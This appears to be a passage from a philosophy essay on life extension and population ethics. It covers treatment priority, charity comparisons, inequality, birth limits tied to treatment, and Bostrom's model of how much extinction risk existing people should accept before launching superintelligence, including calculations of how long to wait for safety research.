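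Population ethics adds little to this choice because both patients already exist. The total, critical-level and person-affecting views all count the years each would gain. On the total view, it also matters that the patient of 20 may go on to have children. Few doctors would want to take that into account, and a rule that did so would disadvantage patients who are infertile or do not want children.

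The fair innings argument could lead to different recommendations as lives get longer. If a reasonable span is whatever people can normally expect, someone who dies at 90 in a society where most people live to 150 has not had a fair innings. The argument would then support giving the treatment to everyone who lacks it before extending anyone's life a second time. If the span stays fixed at 70, a health service would have no special duty to anyone between 70 and 150, however healthy they were.

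### Bed nets or therapy

Views about death also affect judgments about which charities do the most good. The Happier Lives Institute, a research group that ranks charities by their effect on happiness, compared the Against Malaria Foundation with StrongMinds in *The Elephant in the Bednet* (2022). The foundation pays for bed nets, which mostly save the lives of young children. StrongMinds provides group therapy for depression in Africa and saves few lives. The institute measured the benefits of both in wellbeing-adjusted life-years. One wellbeing-adjusted life-year is a one-point rise in life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year.

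They then varied two assumptions. One was the account of death's badness, which could be the deprivation account, the time-relative interest account, or the Epicurean view that death is not bad for the person who dies. The other was the neutral point, the point on the scale at which life is neither good nor bad. If a child will grow up with a satisfaction of 5, each year of her life is worth 5 units when the neutral point is 0, but only 3 when it is 2.

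On the assumptions most favourable to saving lives, bed nets did about 1.3 times as much good per dollar as therapy. On the least favourable assumptions, therapy did about 12 times as much good as bed nets, which then had value only through their other effects, such as higher incomes later in life. The value of bed nets therefore varied about sixteenfold, even with no disagreement about how many children they save. The institute has since cut its estimate for StrongMinds considerably, so the ranking may now differ, but that revision doesn't narrow the range for bed nets.

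The institute did not include research on ageing. The time-relative account would strengthen the case for such research over bed nets, because it discounts the deaths of infants much more heavily than those of adults. With the invented figures used earlier, a newborn who dies loses 82 years but has a time-relative loss of only 4.1, while a woman of 70 who gains 15 years from a treatment has a time-relative gain of 12. Her gain counts for less than a fifth as much as the newborn's loss on the deprivation account, but about three times as much on the time-relative one. Children between one and five, whom the nets also protect, would fall in between. Any such comparison must also allow for the fact that bed nets already work.

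### Denying treatment to some because others cannot have it

Effective treatments for ageing might be expensive at first. The philosopher John K. Davis, in *New Methuselahs* (2018), divides people into the Haves, who can get life extension, the Have-nots, who want it and cannot, and the Will-nots, who turn it down. Some critics think it would be unjust to develop treatments that only the Haves could use. Davis's answer runs roughly as follows:

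1. Taking something from the Haves is justified only if it makes the Have-nots more than marginally better off.
2. A ban would give the Have-nots no extra years. It would spare them some distress at seeing others outlive them.
3. A ban would cost the Haves decades of life.
4. So a ban would be unjust.

In an earlier article Davis called such a ban "collective suttee", after the practice of burning a widow on her husband's funeral pyre. Surgeons transplant livers even though there are too few for everyone, and he sees no reason to treat extra years differently. His first premise allows taxing the Haves to pay for other people's treatment, since that would make the Have-nots much better off.

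The argument is less secure if we add up small losses. Suppose a treatment gives 50 years to one person in ten. For a ban to do more good than harm, it would have to spare each of the other nine a loss worth more than five and a half years of life, which is hard to believe. If only one person in a thousand can have the treatment, the ban need only spare each of the others a loss worth about 18 days, which is more plausible. Davis can say that nobody should lose 50 years to spare other people a few weeks of resentment, however many they are. A defender of the total view cannot say this and would have to argue about the numbers.

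The Have-nots may also become poorer and less powerful, not just resentful. At a real return of 3 per cent a year, a fortune multiplies by more than four in 50 years and by 19 in a century, so long-lived Haves could come to own most of the land and companies. I think this is a better objection than envy, but taxes on wealth would address it more directly than a ban would, and without shortening anyone's life.

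Death is already unequal. Raj Chetty and colleagues (2016), in *The Association Between Income and Life Expectancy in the United States*, found that the richest 1 per cent of American men lived 14.6 years longer than the poorest 1 per cent. Kuruc and Manley add several replies to the inequality objection:

- Sanitation is unequally distributed too, and nobody thinks the world would be better without it.
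- The uptake of a treatment will probably be unequal whenever it arrives. Bringing it forward means that poor people also get it sooner.
- Ageing does most harm to people who live by manual labour and have no pension or health care.
- Gains in health have spread to poor countries faster than gains in income.

The second reply is the most useful, because research budgets affect the date of a treatment more than its price. It assumes that poor people eventually get the treatment. Whether they do depends partly on what the treatment is. Metformin is an old, cheap drug, whereas a new compound under patent would cost far more. Scott and colleagues conclude from the size of their estimates that governments must ensure wide access, since otherwise much of the value would not be realised.

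If supplies were short for only a few years, the order of treatment would matter on most views. A woman of 80 may die before the shortage ends, while a man of 40 can wait ten years and lose little. Treating the oldest first would then save the most lives, and even a supporter of fair innings could accept it, because the man would still be treated later. But if the drug slowed ageing without reversing any of it, the man might gain much more from starting early, and the choice would again resemble the one between the patients of 20 and 70.

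### Tying treatment to having fewer children

Davis takes overpopulation more seriously than inequality. In *Life-Extension and the Malthusian Objection* (2005), he argues that losing a year of life is at least as bad as living that year in a crowded world, so crowding alone cannot justify withholding treatment from people who want it. In *New Methuselahs*, he nevertheless proposes a policy called Forced Choice, under which people who take life extension must accept a limit on how many children they have, while people who refuse it may have as many as they like.

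A stricter version appeared in 2026. Rafi, in *The Life-Legacy Tradeoff*, sets out four rules:

1. Anyone who uses life-extension treatment gives up having biological children for as long as the treatment lasts.
2. The choice is reversible, so a person who stops treatment may have children again.
3. Nobody has to choose either path, but nobody may take both at once.
4. The rules apply to everyone, whatever their wealth or nationality.

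Rafi contrasts this with China's one-child policy, which restricted everyone, and argues that the burden should fall on those who gain most. International treaties would enforce the rules, clinics would apply them when providing treatment, and parents of unplanned children would get a grace period.

Rafi bases the proposal on a mistaken expectation of "geometric" growth if people stop dying. As More pointed out, exponential growth depends on how many children people have, not on how long they live afterwards. With fertility already near or below replacement, banning all births to treated people would be far stricter than necessary.

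The rules are also too weak in one respect. Treatment need not begin before middle age, so a couple could have four children by 40 and start at 45. Someone already in treatment could pause for two years, have a baby and resume. Births might hardly fall. Davis's limit on the total number of children avoids these loopholes. It also allows people to have a child, which would make the choice much less painful for many.

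Neither policy is as voluntary as it sounds. If a hospital gave insulin only to diabetics who agreed to have no children, nobody would be forced to sign, but those who refused would die. Rafi would answer that life extension is extraordinary and artificial, but insulin was extraordinary in 1922 and is still artificial. The comparison is weaker before a treatment becomes part of ordinary medicine, because a person who declines it will still live about as long as people always have.

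Cutas argues that overpopulation can never justify halting the search for life extension or denying access to it. She holds that the right to life should prevail if it conflicts with a right to reproduce or a right to more space and opportunity, though she doubts that all these competing rights exist. Taken strictly, her argument counts against enforcing either proposal. If a treated woman has more children than the scheme allows, the only penalty built into it is to stop her treatment and let her age and die. Other people would then have chosen an involuntary death for her in order to control population.

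But if the right to life outweighs the right to reproduce, a government facing real overcrowding could still limit births in ways that do not threaten anyone's life. It could tax large families, or fine people who exceeded the limit, while continuing to treat them. This would fit Cutas's argument better than Forced Choice does. It would still seriously interfere with reproduction, and governments have a bad record of limiting births, so it would need much better evidence of overcrowding than anyone has now.

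The theories about new lives also disagree about these limits. On the total view, a rule that trades births for longer lives reintroduces the exchange Singer objected to, and a government with room for more people should avoid it. On a person-affecting view, the children who are never born have no complaint, and the burden falls on people who wanted to be parents. Critical-level views fall between the two.

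### Rulers and professors who never retire

Some critics fear that longer lives would keep tyrants in power. Kuruc and Manley reply that dictators' natural deaths are hardly ever followed by democracy and seldom bring down the regime. They also expect longer lives to make countries richer, which tends to favour political freedom. But a regime can survive its ruler's death and still change its policies enormously, as happened after Stalin died in 1953 and Mao in 1976. Spain became a democracy within three years of Franco's death. Averages across past rulers' deaths may also mislead, because critics worry about the rare ruler who could hold power for centuries, and no historical record can show how likely that is.

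There is similar evidence about ideas. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what happened when eminent life scientists died early. Their collaborators published less in the field, but outsiders published more, and the outsiders' papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. Kuruc and Manley answer that a larger and richer population would have more senior posts, and that old scientists are rigid partly because their brains have aged. They calculate that 20 more healthy years would more than double the time a leading researcher spends at her peak. They may be right about ability, but newcomers would still be reluctant to challenge a powerful figure who remains active in the field.

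Universities could limit how long anyone runs a laboratory or edits a journal, and democracies already limit how long presidents serve. Dictators would ignore such limits. But few people would withhold a cancer drug from a whole country so that its dictator might die sooner, and withholding a treatment for ageing would be no easier to defend.

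## Whether existing people should risk extinction for longer lives

Some ways of pursuing longer lives could endanger everyone, whereas a new medicine mostly endangers the people who take it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) examines the largest such gamble, building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). It might soon end ageing, or it might kill everybody. Whether the gamble is worth taking depends largely on whether people who do not exist yet count, so a different view in population ethics can reverse the answer.

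### A 97 per cent risk

Critics have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom instead compares it to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will die without the operation.

He assumes that people alive today have about 40 years left on average, and that advanced AI could reduce everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If p is the probability that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone, launching raises expected lifespan whenever

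(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any p below about 97 per cent.

The cutoff falls to 33 per cent if AI would add only 20 years to the remaining 40. It also falls if the treatments don't reach everyone. If only one person in a hundred received them, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be about 54 years and the cutoff would be 25 per cent.

The inequality also gives the 1,400th year of life the same value as the next one. Bostrom later uses a curve from health economics on which extra years add less and less value. Using that curve here lowers the cutoff only to about 93 per cent, and using Lewis's square root lowers it to 83 per cent. Someone who agrees with MacLean that a full life is enough would accept much less risk than either cutoff allows.

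### How long to wait

Launching now and never launching are not the only options. People could wait while safety research reduces the risk, though some of them would die in the meantime. Rearranging Bostrom's formula shows that the best moment to launch is when p has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly risk of death before launch (1 in 40), m₁ is the yearly risk afterwards (1 in 1,400), and r is the rate of safety progress. If research removes a tenth of the remaining danger each year, r is about 0.105 and the best moment comes when p reaches 19 per cent. Another year of research would then reduce the risk of extinction by about two percentage points. But 2.5 per cent of people would die during that year, and each of them would have had roughly a four-in-five chance of a very long life, so the gain and the loss are about equal.

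The table shows how long existing people should wait at this rate of progress, depending on the risk today. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifespan only | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | No wait | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | No wait | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
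| Extra years add less and less | No wait | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because it shrinks the value of distant centuries but hardly affects the risk of dying soon. A better life after launch shortens the wait, since delay then postpones something more valuable. Even with all these refinements, people would launch at a risk of 18 to 21 per cent in the last three columns.

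Both fast and slow safety progress can favour an early launch. In the lifespan-only version, if the risk today is 50 per cent and research removes a tenth of it each year, the best wait is 9.4 years. If research removes half each year, the best wait is only 3.9 years, because the risk soon becomes small. If research removes a hundredth each year, there is no reason to wait, because people would die faster than the risk shrank.

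Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to launch, because they can then run tests on the system itself. He advises them to reach that point quickly and then perhaps pause for months or a few years before fully deploying the system, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

These waits are probably too short, even if only existing people count. A constant annual risk of death of 1 in 40 gives the right average life expectancy, but it overstates how many people will die in the next few years. At 170,000 deaths a day, only about 1 person in 130 dies each year. With that figure in the formula, p should fall to about 6 per cent before launch. If the risk today is 20 per cent, that would take about 11 years instead of eight months, or somewhat less after accounting for the ageing of today's population.

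### Other ways to live longer

Waiting would also do less harm if ordinary medicine slowed ageing first. Bostrom imagines that we become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 per cent within five years. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now. In one of his scenarios, developers will have a system ready to launch in five years, and the risk of extinction from AI is 80 per cent today. The best pause once the system is ready lengthens from 2.2 years to 7.4 if everyone's mortality has already fallen to that of a young adult, and to 22 years if the discount rate is also lower.

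A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that the paper models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely a breakthrough in longevity medicine is. Bostrom replied that advances in that field would justify waiting longer, but that technical progress has been slow. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which is a reason for any pause to come late.

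Progress has been slow, but governments have spent very little on the biology of ageing, so nobody knows how much faster it could go. In the model, existing people have a further reason to fund that research. Besides lengthening their lives directly, it would let them take more time over dangerous technologies.

### Old people, young people and the worse off

People differ in how much they would lose by waiting. On the formula above, someone with a one-in-five chance of dying each year should favour an immediate launch at any risk below about 65 per cent. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low mortality expected after launch in the model, so she would lose almost nothing by waiting a few years.

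Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. But if people who have already lived a long time count as better off, the young get priority, and they would generally prefer to wait.

He rejects that way of counting with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 without a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He thinks their claims are equally strong, or that the 20-year-old's is stronger. To him, it seems better to compare whole lifespans. By that measure, people now around 80 in rich countries may be the worst off, because younger people can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress. Lewis also compared whole lives, but he opposed longer ones because he included people who might never exist.

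Bostrom accepts that the best date would be much later if living beyond about 70 added little value. He doubts that it would add so little, because successful AI might remove the illness and loneliness that old age now usually brings. He also cites a study that asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of their last year they would trade for being in excellent health during the rest of it. Over two-thirds would trade no more than a month.

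### Killing some people so that others live longer

Bostrom mentions in a footnote that p could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A commenter in the forum discussion pointed out that if we killed 97 per cent of people and the other 3 per cent lived for 1,400 years, the average would be 42 years, which is more than 40. The reasoning that supports taking a 97 per cent risk of extinction therefore also supports mass killing. Anyone who cares at all about future generations should prefer the killing to the extinction risk, because the survivors could have children.

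Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise, not that such a risk is acceptable, and that his later models include more of what matters. He also suggested that killing people at random may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the outcomes score the same, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes.

His first reply is fair. The distinction between killing and allowing progress is less helpful, because launching a system that will probably kill everyone is more than allowing something to happen. In Foot's example, it is more like running over the person trapped on the road than driving past someone who needs rescuing. Most people want to prevent involuntary deaths because they care about those who would die, and that concern counts strongly against exposing eight billion people to a high risk of death without asking them.

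The surgery comparison obscures this problem because the patient decides for herself. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticises Bostrom for ignoring consent and proposes that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step. Bostrom told another critic on the forum that the analysis can inform the choice regardless of who should make it. That is true, but it may still be wrong for a surgeon to impose a risk that a patient could sensibly accept.

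### What existing people want

Bostrom's paper considers only the interests of existing people, and he writes that it "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Nobody can simply choose the date, and an attempt to pause could push the work into military programmes or become a permanent ban. In the forum discussion, he said he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct, but that this could be part of a more plausible view. Haggstrom calls the restriction "a kind of deniability clause" and worries that policymakers will take the results literally.

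The results may not match what existing people want. Haggstrom expects the average person would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. That is a guess, but the Pew Research Center's survey gives it some support, since only about one in nine Americans wanted to live past 100.

People also care about their families. Bostrom thinks this may make little difference overall, because grandparents might want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people might want to hurry for their parents' sake. This seems reasonable for relatives who are already alive. But people also hope for grandchildren who have not been born, and many want humanity to continue after them.

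Extinction is worse for existing people than the same number of separate deaths. A woman who dies at 80 may leave behind her family, her language and the causes she worked for, but if everyone dies at once, she loses these too. According to *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), people who are not purely selfish can partly hedge against their own deaths by having children, but this does not protect against extinction. Bostrom agreed on the forum that some people care about the world not ending, but said that this belonged in a separate analysis of how to minimise extinction risk.

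### Giving future people some weight

Bostrom became known partly for arguing for the opposite priority. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he considered how much is lost by delaying technology if future generations count. He now says it concluded that even very long delays can be best if they make extinction less likely. For example, if humanity could flourish for a billion years, a delay of 1,000 years would lose only a millionth of that future, so the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than one in a million. In a 2013 paper that Haggstrom quotes, Bostrom wrote that reducing that risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth more than a hundred times as much as a million lives.

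It takes very little weight on future people to change the answer. Suppose that, unless superintelligence kills everyone, eight billion people will be alive at any time for the next million years. That is a million future years of life for each person alive today. If each of those years has weight w, launching now is better than never launching when

(1 − p) × (1,400 + 1,000,000w) > 40 + 1,000,000w

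| Weight of a future person's year | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| One-thousandth | 57% |
| One-hundredth | 12% |
| One-tenth | 1.3% |
| Full | 0.14% |

The total view gives future people full weight. McMahan was reluctant to go below one-eighth, and at that weight the highest acceptable risk of extinction is about 1 per cent. The procreation asymmetry gives no weight to future people's happiness, so someone who holds it would have to object to risking extinction for longer lives on other grounds, such as consent.

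A larger future would make the result more extreme. *It's good to create happy people* suggests that the far future could contain 10⁵² people. If so, giving each of them even a trillionth of the weight of someone alive today would rule out accepting any measurable risk of extinction.

But Bostrom stresses that humanity could die out even if nobody launches superintelligence, a risk the calculation leaves out. If other causes, such as engineered pandemics, might end humanity and superintelligence could prevent them, the total view favours the launch date that makes extinction least likely overall. Suppose those causes carry a risk of 0.1 per cent a year until launch, and the risk from AI is 20 per cent today and falls by a tenth each year. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival would then launch after about 29 years, compared with eight months on Bostrom's lifespan-only model.

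A defender of Bostrom's approach argued on the forum that counting every possible future person equally makes everyone alive today count for almost nothing. That view could, for instance, require billions of people to forgo life-saving treatment for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. Many people would find that as hard to accept as the 97 per cent gamble.

People can care about humanity's survival without counting every possible person separately. Another commenter in the forum discussion reran the lifespan-only model on the assumption that existing people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for all future generations. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, existing people would wait 11 years instead of eight months. They could still expect to live about 1,000 more years, and the risk of extinction at launch would be about 6 per cent instead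 of 19.
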